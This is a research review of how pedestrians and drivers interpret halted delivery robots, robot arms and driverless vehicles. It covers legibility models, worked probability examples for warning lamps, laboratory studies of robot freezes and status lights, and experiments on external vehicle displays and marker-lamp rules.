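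Small repeated movements were harder to interpret. In the snow, they showed that a robot was trying to move but could not. But at an airport café, a robot drove towards a gap in the queue, stopped and wiggled slightly from side to side. Everyone in the queue stared at it, and one woman made the gap larger. The robot stayed where it was for a while, turned its steering wheel fully one way and then the other, and finally went round the queue. Its movements showed that it was still active but not where it would go, and they prompted the woman to make room that it did not use.

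People relied heavily on how long a machine had stood still to judge whether it would move again. After a few seconds they assumed it would stay still and walked, as the family did with the car and the passengers did in the airport. But delivery robots in England stood beside wheelie bins for between 30 seconds and more than a minute, and at some scaffolding for a minute, and then carried on. Most of the Waymos that stood for two minutes or longer in the San Francisco blackout also eventually drove off. A long halt is therefore poor evidence that a machine has shut down, and it may be more dangerous than a short one because it makes people confident that the machine won't move.

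Starship's robots carry an orange blinking flag, white front lights and red rear indicators, yet Pelikan and colleagues describe nobody who drew a conclusion from them. This suggests that people looked first at what the robot was doing and what was around it. The lights may still have helped, since a camera cannot record what somebody noticed without reacting.

People generally tried passing or touching a robot to see whether they could. They walked round the robots and pushed them with a foot, which is easy when a robot is only knee-high. The studies have no comparable evidence about people touching halted cars, so the Tallinn findings are a weak guide to whether a motorist would dare to open the door of a driverless taxi.

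The footage is least informative about who could move the machine. At the airport, a member of the cleaning staff wearing a tag accompanied the robots and researchers during filming, and nobody asked the group who they were. One Tallinn commenter wondered whether a robot's request for help came from the robot or from a low-paid worker speaking remotely. Even the English researchers, who followed the robots for days, could not tell when a human operator had taken over.

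### What the footage adds and what it misses

Incident records start when somebody complains, crashes or posts a surprising video. No agency would have recorded the mother hurrying her child past a cleaning robot, but such moments show how a misreading develops before anyone is hurt. Video also preserves the order of events. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who stopped work and stood aside to let a delivery robot through. The robot slowed down, and the cleaner, tired of waiting for it to pass, told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Without the earlier footage, the kick would look like vandalism.

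The samples are small, and the researchers chose them because they were interesting. The airport study covers two robots in one building, and the researchers describe the clips they present as "revealing edge cases". For the car footage, uploaders chose which drives to post and researchers then chose episodes from them, so it cannot show how often halts confuse people.

Filming can also change what people do. Brown and colleagues walked beside the robots with cameras and signs, and they acknowledge that passengers may have paid the robots more attention as a result. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova worked alone and could not watch and take notes at the same time. She later criticised her observations as too unsystematic for a count and not detailed enough for good ethnography.

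As with the bystanders' videos of robotaxis, viewers have to infer what people believe from what they do. Reeves and colleagues point out that they could not know whether somebody was meeting a delivery robot for the first time or the hundredth. Walking behind the robots helped them interpret what they saw, but when they describe somebody as confused, they are still inferring it from a pause, a stare or a change of direction.

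In August 2022, Dobrosovestnova interviewed seven people she had seen interacting with robots in the street, for 10 to 20 minutes each. The interviews were about what the robots meant in people's daily lives, not what each person had expected a halted robot to do next.

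## How observers infer what a halted machine is doing: the legibility model and laboratory tests with robots

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people what they think a robot is doing and compare the answers with what it is actually doing. Street footage doesn't allow this comparison, so laboratory tests give more direct evidence of when people misread a halted machine. Their weakness is that most participants watch videos of robots indoors and lose nothing by guessing wrong. Much of this research builds on the legibility model that Dragan and colleagues published in 2013, which describes how an observer infers a robot's goal from its movement.

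### The observer's guess as a formula

The model rests on the principle of rational action, the idea in psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Suppose a robot's hand has moved from a starting point S to a point Q and could be heading for any of several goals. The observer's probability for each goal G is then:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−c − m(Q, G)) / exp(−m(S, G))

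The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one calculates the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total. The terms are:

- P(G), the prior, is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved.
- c is the cost of the path so far, such as its length.
- m(Q, G) is the cheapest remaining cost, from where the hand is now to the goal.
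- m(S, G) is the cheapest cost from the start to the goal. Dividing by its exponential keeps distant goals from looking unlikely merely because they are far away.

The formula therefore penalises detours. G remains plausible if the hand's route through Q has only a slightly higher cost than the direct route, but its probability falls exponentially as that difference grows.

In an invented example, two cups stand on a table 6 units apart, each 5 units from the hand, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. The observer initially thinks both cups equally likely and expects the hand to favour shorter paths. The hand moves 2.5 units straight towards the right-hand cup. Reaching that cup still takes 5 units in all, but reaching the left-hand cup would now take 7.4, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 92%. If the hand instead swings out wide to the right for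 2.5 units, the total path is 0.9 units longer than the direct route for the right-hand cup and 3.8 units longer for the left-hand cup. The observer then gives the right-hand cup 95%, so the wide swing is more legible, though less predictable.

The legibility of a movement is the probability observers assign to the robot's true goal, averaged over time, with early moments weighted more. The weight can be the time remaining, which falls steadily from 10 to 0 in a ten-second movement. A robot scores well if people guess its goal early, while they can still act on the guess.

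The formula compares only the goals on its list, so a more and more exaggerated swing to the right can keep raising the probability of the right-hand cup. A real observer would start to wonder whether the arm was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a movement could stray from the expected one. In their tests with novices, legibility rose within the limit, but movements beyond it confused people and left them less confident about what the robot intended.

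Later researchers have kept the definitions but not always the formula. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes a comparison of ten legibility methods in which one by Bodden and colleagues performed best. The general idea that people infer goals from detours is better supported than the formula.

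### Why a halt is hard to read

When the hand stops at Q, the cost of the path stops growing and the remaining distance to each goal stays the same. The formula therefore gives the same probabilities after one second as after ten minutes.

Bystanders need to work out why a car has stopped, not where it is going. A yielding car, a pausing car and a failed car may all have followed the same path to the same stop line, so an observer who has only the path must rely on prior expectations. At a junction, those strongly favour a car that is waiting its turn.

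The legibility model also suits a halt badly because it gives extra weight to what a machine reveals at the start, which people who arrive after the stop do not see.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, while designing movements for a robot arm to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity. They built its motion from movement towards or away from the target, movement around the target, and small twists that leave the hand in place. Inactivity has none of these components, so they judged it "not realizable as a distinguishable expressive stimulus" and tested only the other four states. They also note that the standard ISO 10218-2:2025 limits the speed, distance and contact force of robots that work beside people, but does not specify how a robot should communicate its intent.

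People looking at a halted machine must rely on evidence other than motion, such as how long it has stood there and what lights it shows. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) took a step in this direction by treating timing as the observation from which people infer what they can't see, such as a robot's confidence or the weight of the object it carries. Inferences from lights can be modeled in the same way.

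### A car at a junction, in numbers

Suppose a driverless car has halted at a junction. From experience, an observer thinks there is a 0.90 chance that it is yielding, a 0.08 chance that it is pausing for remote help and a 0.02 chance that it will stay stopped until staff come. These numbers are illustrative.

The car then stands still for 60 seconds. Few yielding cars wait that long, so the chance of seeing this is 0.05 if the car is yielding. It is 0.5 if the car is pausing and 1 if it has stopped until staff come. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.045, 0.040 and 0.020. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.105, gives 43%, 38% and 19%. After a minute, the observer has good reason to doubt that the car is yielding, but no explanation is clearly the most likely.

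Now the car's hazard lights come on. Suppose that 2% of yielding cars would show them, and 80% of cars in each of the other two states. The probability that the car is yielding drops to 2%, while the probability that it is pausing rises to 65% and that it has made a full stop to 33%. Pausing is still twice as likely as a full stop, as it was before the lights came on, because cars in both states use them equally often. A pedestrian who takes the lights as a sign that the car is dead would be wrong two times in three.

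Suppose instead that the car has a lamp meant only for full stops, and that 1% of yielding cars, 5% of pausing cars and 80% of fully stopped cars would have it lit. When the lamp lights up, the probabilities become 2% that the car is yielding, 11% that it is pausing and 87% that it has fully stopped.

| What the observer knows | Yielding | Pausing for remote help | Stopped until staff come |
|---|---|---|---|
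| The car has just halted | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| It has stood still for 60 seconds | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| The same, with hazard lights on | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| The same, with the full-stop lamp lit | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| The same, with the full-stop lamp dark | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| The same, with a lit lamp the observer doesn't know | 43% | 38% | 19% |

Each of the last four rows starts from the 60-second row. A dark lamp is also useful to someone who knows that the car has one, because it makes a full stop unlikely and means the car may move. Someone who has never seen such a lamp would consider a dark one equally likely in all three states, so it doesn't change their estimate of what the car is doing. The lamp's value therefore depends on teaching people what it means, which researchers have studied mostly with vehicle signals.

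How much a lit lamp tells observers also depends on how common pauses are. In a blackout like San Francisco's, pausing might be as likely as yielding. With priors of 0.49 for each and 0.02 for a full stop, the same lit lamp would raise the probability of a full stop to only 56%, because many cars are pausing and one in twenty of them lights the lamp by mistake. If only one in 200 did so, the probability would be 92%. A lamp that works well on an ordinary day could mislead people in a mass stop unless such mistakes are very rare.

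Even a perfect reading would leave the lane blocked, though the motorist behind could go round at once if there was room.

### Pauses that look like thinking

People bring strong prior expectations to robots as well as cars. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people took turns with a one-armed robot to solve puzzles. The robot was made to fail in three of the six rounds. It picked up a piece and froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too little and carried on without a piece. None of the participants had worked with robots before.

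Participants who saw all three failures rated the freeze as clearly the least severe. One described it as "more like a 'processing time'", and another thought the robot had just needed longer. The robot did always resume, but one that had really broken down would have looked the same for those 15 seconds. Another participant found it uncomfortable to wait for the robot to do something.

After a failure, the robot either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. Acknowledging a failed grip or a misplaced piece raised people's trust in the robot, but acknowledging a freeze made no statistically significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that mentioning the freeze may even have lowered trust by drawing attention to something people had barely noticed.

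These results provide little evidence about whether an explanation would help bystanders during a halt, because the robot spoke only after it had moved again, when nobody needed to decide whether to wait or step in. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), an online video experiment, has a similar limit because viewers judged how reliable the robot was, not whether a frozen robot was about to move. Physical slips harmed perceived reliability most, followed by freezes, and ratings recovered quickly once the robot succeeded, without any apology.

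Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) report in *Expressing Thought* that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a robot that is computing its next movement for an idle one, and have narrowly missed being hit by its arm or treads. A robot normally keeps still while it plans, then moves suddenly. Both the puzzle players and these researchers saw a motionless robot, but only the players expected it to resume.

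The movement around a pause affects how people interpret it. Bector and colleagues showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object. When the arm moved directly, 46 of the 55 thought a shorter pause looked more confident. When it repeatedly advanced and drew back, 36 thought longer pauses looked more hesitant. When it scanned from side to side on the way, opinion split 24 to 22, so the length of the pause had no clear effect on how curious the arm looked.

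Observers in other experiments also read pauses in conflicting ways. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* found that pausing made a robot seem less confident and had a much stronger effect than changes of speed. But in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people who watched a real arm rated it as more intelligent when it stopped for longer before lifting an object. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible, since a person who stops before lifting something may look careful or unsure.

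Bector and colleagues also asked viewers to name the state that each of four movements expressed. Of the 55 viewers, 47 recognised confidence, 38 fear, 34 hesitance and 29 curiosity. These figures probably overstate how recognisable the movements were, because the viewers saw all four videos together with a list of labels and could match some by elimination. Before they saw the list, they most often called the hesitant arm "confused". All four arms were moving for much of the time, whereas a machine that has finished its safe stop is motionless.

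### Movements that show what a robot cannot do

Some robots stop because something outside them blocks the task, even though their motors still work. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for showing people what such a robot is attempting and why it can't succeed. When a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot's hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises. When a shelf won't move, the hand stays against it while the rest of the robot presses forward.

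A computer finds these movements by searching for the one that most resembles a successful attempt while keeping the hand where it got stuck and avoiding collisions. It also penalizes jerky motion. Resemblance is hard to define. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift made the elbow go down, and copying the path of each body part made the robot swing sideways when it was supposed to push. The version that worked for all five test tasks made the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the motion the hand would have made if it had not got stuck.

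Two preliminary studies, each with 60 online participants, determined the timing and number of attempts. Participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, which 58% ranked first among three timings. Three attempts made both the goal and the cause clearer than one did.

The main study had 120 participants, who watched a simulated robot fail at one of the five tasks. Half saw the new movements. The other half saw the robot repeat the failed action, the best automatic method until then, with the same timing and number of repeats. Participants then ranked four possible goals, and 95% of those who saw the new movements put the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gain was largest when the robot was pushing a shelf, since an arm touching a shelf could be doing many things, whereas a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

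Participants also ranked five possible causes. The three wrong ones were that the robot had broken down or crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission. The researchers treated a fourth, that the robot was too weak, as plausible because it was close to the truth. The correct cause had an average rank of 3.02 among people who saw the repeated failure and 1.98 among those who saw the new movements. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so seeing the robot repeat the failed action gave people practically no help in working out why it was stuck.

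When a driverless car halts, people also need to tell a breakdown from a wait for permission. The experiment is therefore encouraging, but only for machines whose parts all work. The robot's situation resembles that of a car trapped behind a barrier, which a passer-by could move if they understood the problem. Participants said they wanted to help the robot more when it used the new movements, but they were rating a video and did not have to lift the cup themselves.

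*ELEGNT* (2025) describes a robot shaped like a desk lamp that stretches towards a note before displaying a message saying it has failed. One participant said the robot "seemed to struggle", which was roughly the intended reading. Another disliked the way it gathered momentum, which looked fake, and a third warned that people might grow impatient if expressive movement slowed the task down. Motorists stuck behind a halted machine would probably be even less patient with such movement.

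### Reactions to failure and false confidence

Takayama and colleagues used animation to test whether a robot should react visibly when a task succeeds or fails. A professional animator made clips of a wheeled research robot opening a door, delivering a drink, directing a visitor, and asking for help to plug itself in. Each of 273 online viewers saw the robot succeed at two tasks and fail at two. Some viewers saw it rise slightly and roll away briskly after a success, and sink and move off slowly after a failure. The others saw no reaction.

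Viewers rated the robot that reacted as smarter than the one that did not, at 4.72 versus 3.86 on a seven-point scale. Success raised the rating by about the same amount, to 4.74. The study did not check whether the reactions helped people understand that the task had failed, so it remains open whether the visible slump would help someone decide to step in.

The researchers tested whether viewers understood what the robot showed before it acted. In some clips, the robot looked at the object and seemed to consider it first. Viewers of these clips rated their confidence in their interpretation at 5.69 out of 7, compared with 5.20 for viewers of the other clips. However, their descriptions matched the robot's purpose no more often. Accuracy depended much more on the scene, as 84% of descriptions were right for the robot at the door, where the door was a strong clue, but only 29% were right for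 the robot directing a visitor.

A signal that makes bystanders more certain about what a halted vehicle will do, but no more accurate, can put them in danger. People who are unsure whether a car will move are likely to keep away from its bumper, but they may step in front of it if they wrongly feel sure it will stay still. Experiments that ask participants only how clear a signal seemed could therefore favour a dangerous design.

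### Lights for states that people can't see

Lights can show a machine's state while it stands still. Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016), in *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions*, tested them on CoBot, a robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a university building. Baraka and Veloso (2020), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, reported the experiment in full, along with the earlier design work and a test with passers-by.

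To help choose the signals, 38 people with a background in robotics, engineering or design compared light patterns and colours. They preferred red for a robot whose path was blocked and a slow, soft blue pattern for one waiting for help. A green bar on a red background was the most popular way to show progress. When the robot was in use, however, people confused the red background with the signal for a blocked path, so the designers changed it to dark blue.

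In the experiment, 42 people, few of whom had worked with robots, watched nine videos of CoBot. Half saw it with its lights on and half with them off. In three videos something blocked its path, in three it was waiting for a person to act, and in three it was partway through a process such as charging. One video showed the robot stopped in a corridor facing a person, and viewers had to decide whether it had recognised the person, had detected an obstacle, needed help or was offering its services.

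Viewers who saw the lights chose the right answer 75.66% of the time, compared with 56.08% without them, although nobody had explained the signals beforehand. The improvement was similar across the videos, including ones unlike those the designers had chosen the lights for. This is encouraging for the full-stop lamp in the worked example, because it suggests that people can partly understand some lights at first sight. But viewers chose from four explanations, which makes an unfamiliar light much easier to interpret than it would be on a street.

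The lights did not significantly change viewers' confidence. This is better for safety than the effect of the animated robot's show of forethought, which made people more confident but no more accurate.

In the passer-by test, CoBot stood beside lifts on three floors of the building with a request for help on its screen, because it can't press a lift button. With its blue lights on, 17 of 30 people pressed the button for it, compared with 7 of 30 with the lights off. The numbers on each floor were small, and the gap varied from seven people against one to four against three. The lights may have helped people understand what the robot needed, or may only have drawn their attention to the screen. Either way, the lights got the robot moving more often because helping took one press of a button. A passer-by who understands what a stopped taxi is doing has no comparable way to move it.

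CoBot's designers also had to decide what a single light strip should show when two states applied at once. They gave a blocked path priority over a request for help, and a request for help priority over an ordinary escort. A car that has lost a sensor and is also waiting for advice would need a similar rule. The safest rule would be to light a full-stop lamp only when the car can't move off by itself, even if the lamp then stays off on some cars that won't move.

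### Signals that survive a fault

A serious objection to expressive movement after a safe stop is that the fault may have left the machine unable to move, or that moving may be dangerous.

The method of Kwon and colleagues works only if the robot can still detect that it is stuck, identify what is stopping it, calculate a movement and carry it out. The calculation takes about half a second when the base stays still and a few seconds when it moves, which is quick enough to use during a task. But Kwon and colleagues say the method can't express failures of grasping or perception. A driverless car that has lost its lidar has a perception failure, and it also can't detect whether anyone is standing next to it.

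Movement is a risk even when all sensors are working. Takayama and colleagues used animations partly because the real robot's expressive movements did not yet include collision avoidance, which made them risky near participants. A car that rocked back and forth to show that it was stuck could hit someone. It would also demonstrate that it could still move, when people need to know that a fully stopped car will not move. As the Cruise case showed, a few metres of movement after a collision can cause terrible injuries. The objection to signalling with movement is right for cars that have already stopped.

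It applies less to the seconds before the stop. A vehicle whose system still works well enough can make its manoeuvre easy to read by signalling early, slowing steadily and pulling in to the kerb. Under the legibility formula, a yielding car has no reason to pull in, so a car at the kerb is probably not just waiting its turn. People who arrive later can still see where it stopped. But pulling over doesn't distinguish a pause from a full stop, and a car that loses its steering or its view of the road may not be able to do it.

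A robot can also move small parts while its wheels are stopped. The robot in *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), built to resemble a pavement delivery robot, had a motorised flagpole that waved to attract attention and turned as if looking for help. A moving flag is far less dangerous than a moving vehicle, although it still needs power and a working controller.

A status light that stays on after a fault can mislead people. On CoBot, the main computer works out the robot's state and sends it to a small separate controller, which runs the lights. If the main computer crashed, a controller built this way might keep showing the last pattern it had received, such as a progress bar, after the robot had stopped working. Engineers could give the controller its own battery and program it to switch to the full-stop signal whenever messages from the main computer stop for a few seconds. The controller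 would also have to confirm that the wheels were locked, because the robot might still be able to roll after the crash.

A machine that loses all power needs a signal that works without electricity, such as a flag that an electromagnet holds up until the current fails. None of these studies tested such a device, and a passer-by would still have to know what a dropped flag meant.

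## Experiments on lamps and displays for people outside the vehicle

Researchers have tested hundreds of lamps, symbols and messages meant for people outside a driverless vehicle. In the usual experiment, a participant wears a virtual reality headset and stands at the kerb of a simulated street. A car approaches, with or without a lit display, and either gives way or drives on. The participant crosses or waits, then rates how safe the crossing felt and how much they trusted the car. Some researchers use video clips, projected rooms or a real car with a hidden driver instead.

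The design is better suited to studying a moving car that may give way than one that has already stopped, because participants rarely have to work out why the car has stopped or whether it will set off again.

### What the field has studied

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, of which 563 dealt mainly with external displays. Pedestrians appeared in 424 of the studies, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Only three considered specialised groups such as construction workers and first responders. Passenger cars were the most common vehicle, and lights and screens were by far the most common designs.

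The earlier reviews that Tran and colleagues compared largely agree that a display should show what the vehicle is doing or is about to do, and leave the decision to cross to the pedestrian. An instruction such as "walk" can reach the wrong person when several people are waiting, and the vehicle may not be able to predict what other traffic will do.

Reviewers still disagree about whether vehicles need such displays and, if so, which kind. Lights are abstract, so people have to learn what they mean. Text is clearer, but only to people who can read the language, and sounds are hard to hear on a noisy street. Virtual reality experiments tend to find clear benefits from the displays, while tests with physical prototypes have produced more mixed results.

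Very little of this research concerns safe stops. Tran and colleagues did not count such studies separately. Their nearest category, which covers malfunctions, misleading signals, negative effects and overtrust, contains 14 publications, about 2.5% of the 563. A study of a faulty display on a car that drives normally would belong there, so the count overstates the work on stopped vehicles. The review mentions that some messages designed for drivers concern minimal risk manoeuvres, so a few more studies may be in other categories. Nearly all the other studies are about ordinary driving, especially yielding.

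### A shuttle that makes a safe stop

Two German video experiments come much closer to the situation of a motorist behind a stopping vehicle. In *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers*, Hub, Hess and colleagues (2023) showed licensed drivers 15-second animations seen from the driver's seat of a car behind an automated shuttle. Both vehicles were travelling at 30 km/h when the shuttle braked and stopped at the kerb, with no bus stop or waiting passenger in sight.

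In the first experiment, 102 people each watched clips of the shuttle braking at 1, 2 and 2.5 metres per second squared. A third saw only its brake lights, a third saw brake lights and a turn indicator, and a third saw brake lights and hazard lights. After each clip, everyone rated the likelihood of a scheduled stop and of an emergency stop, each from 1 to 7.

Viewers' answers depended on how hard the shuttle braked. When it braked gently, the average rating was 5.18 for a scheduled stop and 2.48 for an emergency. At 2 metres per second squared, the ratings were 3.99 and 3.66, so viewers were nearly undecided. Braking harder than that made no significant difference.

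The hazard lights had no statistically significant effect on either rating. The result for emergency stops was close to significant (p = 0.061), and a test with groups of 34 people could fail to detect a modest effect. Still, most rules for safe stops rely on hazard lights, and in this test they did not reliably help drivers tell an unplanned stop from a planned one.

Hazard lights also did little to make the shuttle's behaviour easier to understand. On a scale from 1 to 6, viewers rated its clarity 3.92 with hazard lights and 3.72 with brake lights alone, a difference that was not significant. The turn indicator scored higher, at 4.59. An indicator shows which way a vehicle is going, and drivers in Germany expect one from a vehicle that is pulling in to the kerb. Hazard lights flash the same lamps on both sides, so they don't show a direction.

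The effect of braking is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Hub and colleagues excluded 29 people, most of them for not confidently noticing any difference in how the shuttle braked. Real traffic would include such drivers. All three braking levels were well below the EU's target limit of 4 metres per second squared for these manoeuvres, so a harder stop might look more like an emergency.

In the second experiment, Hub and colleagues kept the braking at 2 metres per second squared and showed six combinations of signals to 97 people. One new signal was a band of cyan light around the shuttle, which glowed steadily during normal driving and pulsed slowly during braking. The other was the German road sign for danger, shown on a display in the rear window.

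| Signals, besides brake lights | Easy to understand (1 to 6) | Felt critical (1 to 7) | People who chose it as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lights only after the stop | 2.83 | 4.35 | 1 |
| Turn indicator, then hazard lights after the stop | 4.14 | 2.77 | 31 |
| Hazard lights throughout | 3.78 | 3.14 | 8 |
| Hazard lights and light band | 4.05 | 2.98 | 8 |
| Hazard lights and danger sign | 4.63 | 2.48 | 30 |
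| Hazard lights, light band and danger sign | 4.76 | 2.35 | 19 |

The danger sign, which people already know from the roadside, brought the clearest improvement. The light band was new to them, and adding it to hazard lights did not significantly improve understanding. The shuttle that showed hazard lights only after it had stopped did worst on nearly every measure. According to Hub and colleagues, this is the minimum German law requires, because a vehicle must switch on its hazard lights only once it has reached its minimal risk condition.

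These ratings are weaker evidence of comprehension than they seem, because Hub and colleagues had told participants that the shuttle was about to make a safety stop and had explained the new signals. Participants were judging how well each combination suited a meaning they already knew, but motorists in the street have had no such briefing. Neither experiment tested whether participants could predict if the shuttle would move again or asked them whom they would call.

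### One light with several meanings

Researchers often use the pulsing cyan band, but mostly to show that a car is yielding. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested such a band in virtual reality on 40 people, most of them students. Participants walked as pedestrians, drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and rode a stationary bicycle with a fan blowing at them. Each person did every role with and without the light, in quiet and busier scenes. Nobody had explained the light to them.

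People felt safer with the light on. Their average safety rating rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3. Their rating of how well they understood the car rose from 3.11 to 3.93 out of 5, and they found the task less mentally demanding. The benefits were similar in all three roles, so Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design could serve everyone.

People's behavior varied more. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with the light on, while cyclists entered about 1.4 seconds later. The light did not significantly change how long pedestrians waited. Overall, cyclists felt less safe than pedestrians and drivers.

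Colley's experiment is decent evidence that one signal can work for different road users when a car is yielding, but it did not test a failure, a pause for remote help or a safe stop. Its slow cyan pulse meant that the car was giving way, while nearly the same pulse on Hub's shuttle meant that the vehicle was braking for a safety stop. A pedestrian who had learned the signal from yielding cars might step out in front of a shuttle that was in trouble and had not detected them. The shuttle's pulse also ended when it came to rest, so people who arrived later would not have seen it.

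Signals are harder to interpret when several vehicles give them at once. Tran and colleagues found 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, and interest has grown since 2021. Pedestrians in Colley's study watched both automated and ordinary cars go by, but had to interpret only the one that stopped for them. Drivers in the San Francisco blackout faced several halted cars at once.

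*Investigating the Effects of External Communication* comes closer to testing a stop whose purpose is hard to guess. In one of its two virtual reality scenarios, an automated car blocked a junction to let an emergency vehicle pass. The 17 participants, who drove ordinary cars, felt safer and less mentally burdened when the automated cars communicated with them, but the unfamiliar manoeuvre still confused them. A display may therefore calm drivers who don't understand why a car is blocking them. That helps if they wait patiently, but it could be dangerous if they start to drive round the car.

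### Explaining the signal beforehand

For *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe tested a real car in Japan with a display that showed "ugokimasen", roughly "not moving", once the car had stopped. The message would suit almost any kind of stop, and they recognised that it was vague. A pedestrian could think the car had broken down and needed help, when it was waiting for the pedestrian to cross.

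The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, crossed in front of the car 20 times in a closed underground car park. The researchers used a left-hand-drive car and hid the real driver behind mirror film. The right-hand seat, where Japanese pedestrians expect a driver, was either empty or held a person pretending to drive. The car averaged about 4 km/h. After each crossing, participants rated how easy it was to understand the car's intention and how easy it was to predict its behaviour.

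When the pretend driver waved them across, participants strongly agreed that the intention was easy to understand after 59% of crossings. The figure was 23% with an empty seat and no message, and 54% when the message was added. It rose to 66% after Liu and colleagues explained and demonstrated the display.

The explanation had a larger effect on how well people thought they could predict the car. They strongly agreed that its behaviour was easy to predict after 43% of crossings when the message was unexplained and 61% when it had been explained. People learned from the instructions that the message appeared when the car had detected a pedestrian and stopped, blinked twice before the car set off, and then went out. The EU rules on leaving a safe stop do not require a warning like the two blinks.

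Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Every participant saw the four versions in the same order, so the explained display always came last, after 15 crossings. The researchers also asked people how well they understood the car but did not test whether they were right. Someone who took "not moving" to mean a breakdown could still have found the car easy to understand.

Not every passer-by can be given a demonstration, but driving lessons and public campaigns could teach people a signal if all manufacturers used the same one. A short text on the vehicle might also help, since people who can read the language are unlikely to confuse "waiting, may move" with "switched off, will not move".

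### When the display is wrong

People who learn to trust a signal may keep trusting it when it fails. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested this with 60 people in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, where participants could walk about and see their own bodies. A car approached from behind a bend at 48 km/h, and a white band of light pulsed when the car was going to yield. The researchers had made the band thicker and brighter after some people overlooked it in pilot tests.

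The light was reliable for the first 36 crossings. On the next one, it came on when the car was 38 metres from the participant, but the car kept going and was less than three seconds away. In this first failure, 35% of participants walked onto the road, and the car hit some of them. General recklessness doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had already excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that were not yielding.

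Participants then rated the risk as very high and their trust as very low, but both ratings soon recovered. After twelve normal crossings, the light failed again. Everyone who was used to seeing it come on one second before the car braked stayed off the road. Some of those used to seeing it come on one second after braking began walked out again. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, while the others had had less time to learn this.

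A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people each make 12 crossings in virtual reality. The car showed a green walking figure when it was going to stop and a yellow hand when it was not. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth crossing. All nine waited, including those for whom the car had stopped completely while showing the yellow hand.

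The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only four or five of Holländer's participants saw the dangerous error, a green figure on a car that kept going. If each of them had had a 35% chance of walking out, as in Leeds, there would have been a 12% to 18% chance that none of them did. The experiment was therefore too small to show that people are safe from this error.

Holländer's participants also followed the display in all 207 crossings in which it was correct, and their trust recovered immediately after the error. Seven of the nine who had seen the wrong display said at the end that the car had behaved as expected. People may quickly forget a single failure that did them no harm, in which case bystanders would seldom report faulty signals.

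Lamps and displays on stopped vehicles call for the same caution. The yellow hand on a stationary car made people wait unnecessarily. A lamp could also make the opposite error and mark a car as shut down when it can still drive away. The person it misleads may be standing at the bumper or reaching under the car, with even less time to get clear than the people in Leeds had.

### The marker lamp and its limits

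Regulators have adopted little from these experiments. The marker lamp is the signal that has progressed furthest. SAE International published J3134, its recommended practice for these lamps, in 2019 and revised it in December 2025. Singapore's trial rules require distinctive lighting on vehicles in automated mode, according to Tran and colleagues, and China drafted specifications for marker lamps in 2023. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise marker lamps. The UN's 2022 recommendations left the choice to each country.

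A marker lamp shows that the automated driving system is engaged, but not what it is doing. The lamp would look the same on a car that was cruising, waiting at an unlit traffic light for a remote assistant or pulling over because a sensor had failed. After a safe stop, the lamp stays on only if the system stays engaged, and the UN's experts are still discussing when the driving feature should deactivate. If the lamp goes out, the car looks like an ordinary one whose driver has walked away; otherwise it looks as if it has paused.

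Two experiments suggest that people gain little from knowing that a car is driving itself. In Liu's experiment, people found the driverless car hardest to understand when it had a conspicuous marker for automated mode on its bonnet but no message. Hub and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Lau and colleagues in which pedestrians felt safer with a display of the car's intention to yield than with one that showed only its automated status.

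The lamp could still be useful when a car makes a safe stop with someone in the driver's seat. A police officer who sees a person slumped at the wheel would learn from a lit lamp that software may still control the car. If the driver's seat is empty, the officer can guess this without the lamp.

ISO/PAS 23735:2025 gives guidance on the ergonomics of visual signals from automated vehicles to people outside. It is a publicly available specification, which the standards body ISO can issue before its members are ready to agree on a full international standard. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

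Older lighting laws are a firmer constraint. Federal standards in the United States and Canada govern the colours and flashing of vehicle lamps, and a UN regulation allows only white symbols to be projected onto the road. These limits prevent confusing displays of coloured lights, but they may also stop a manufacturer from using a good signal for a completed safe stop.

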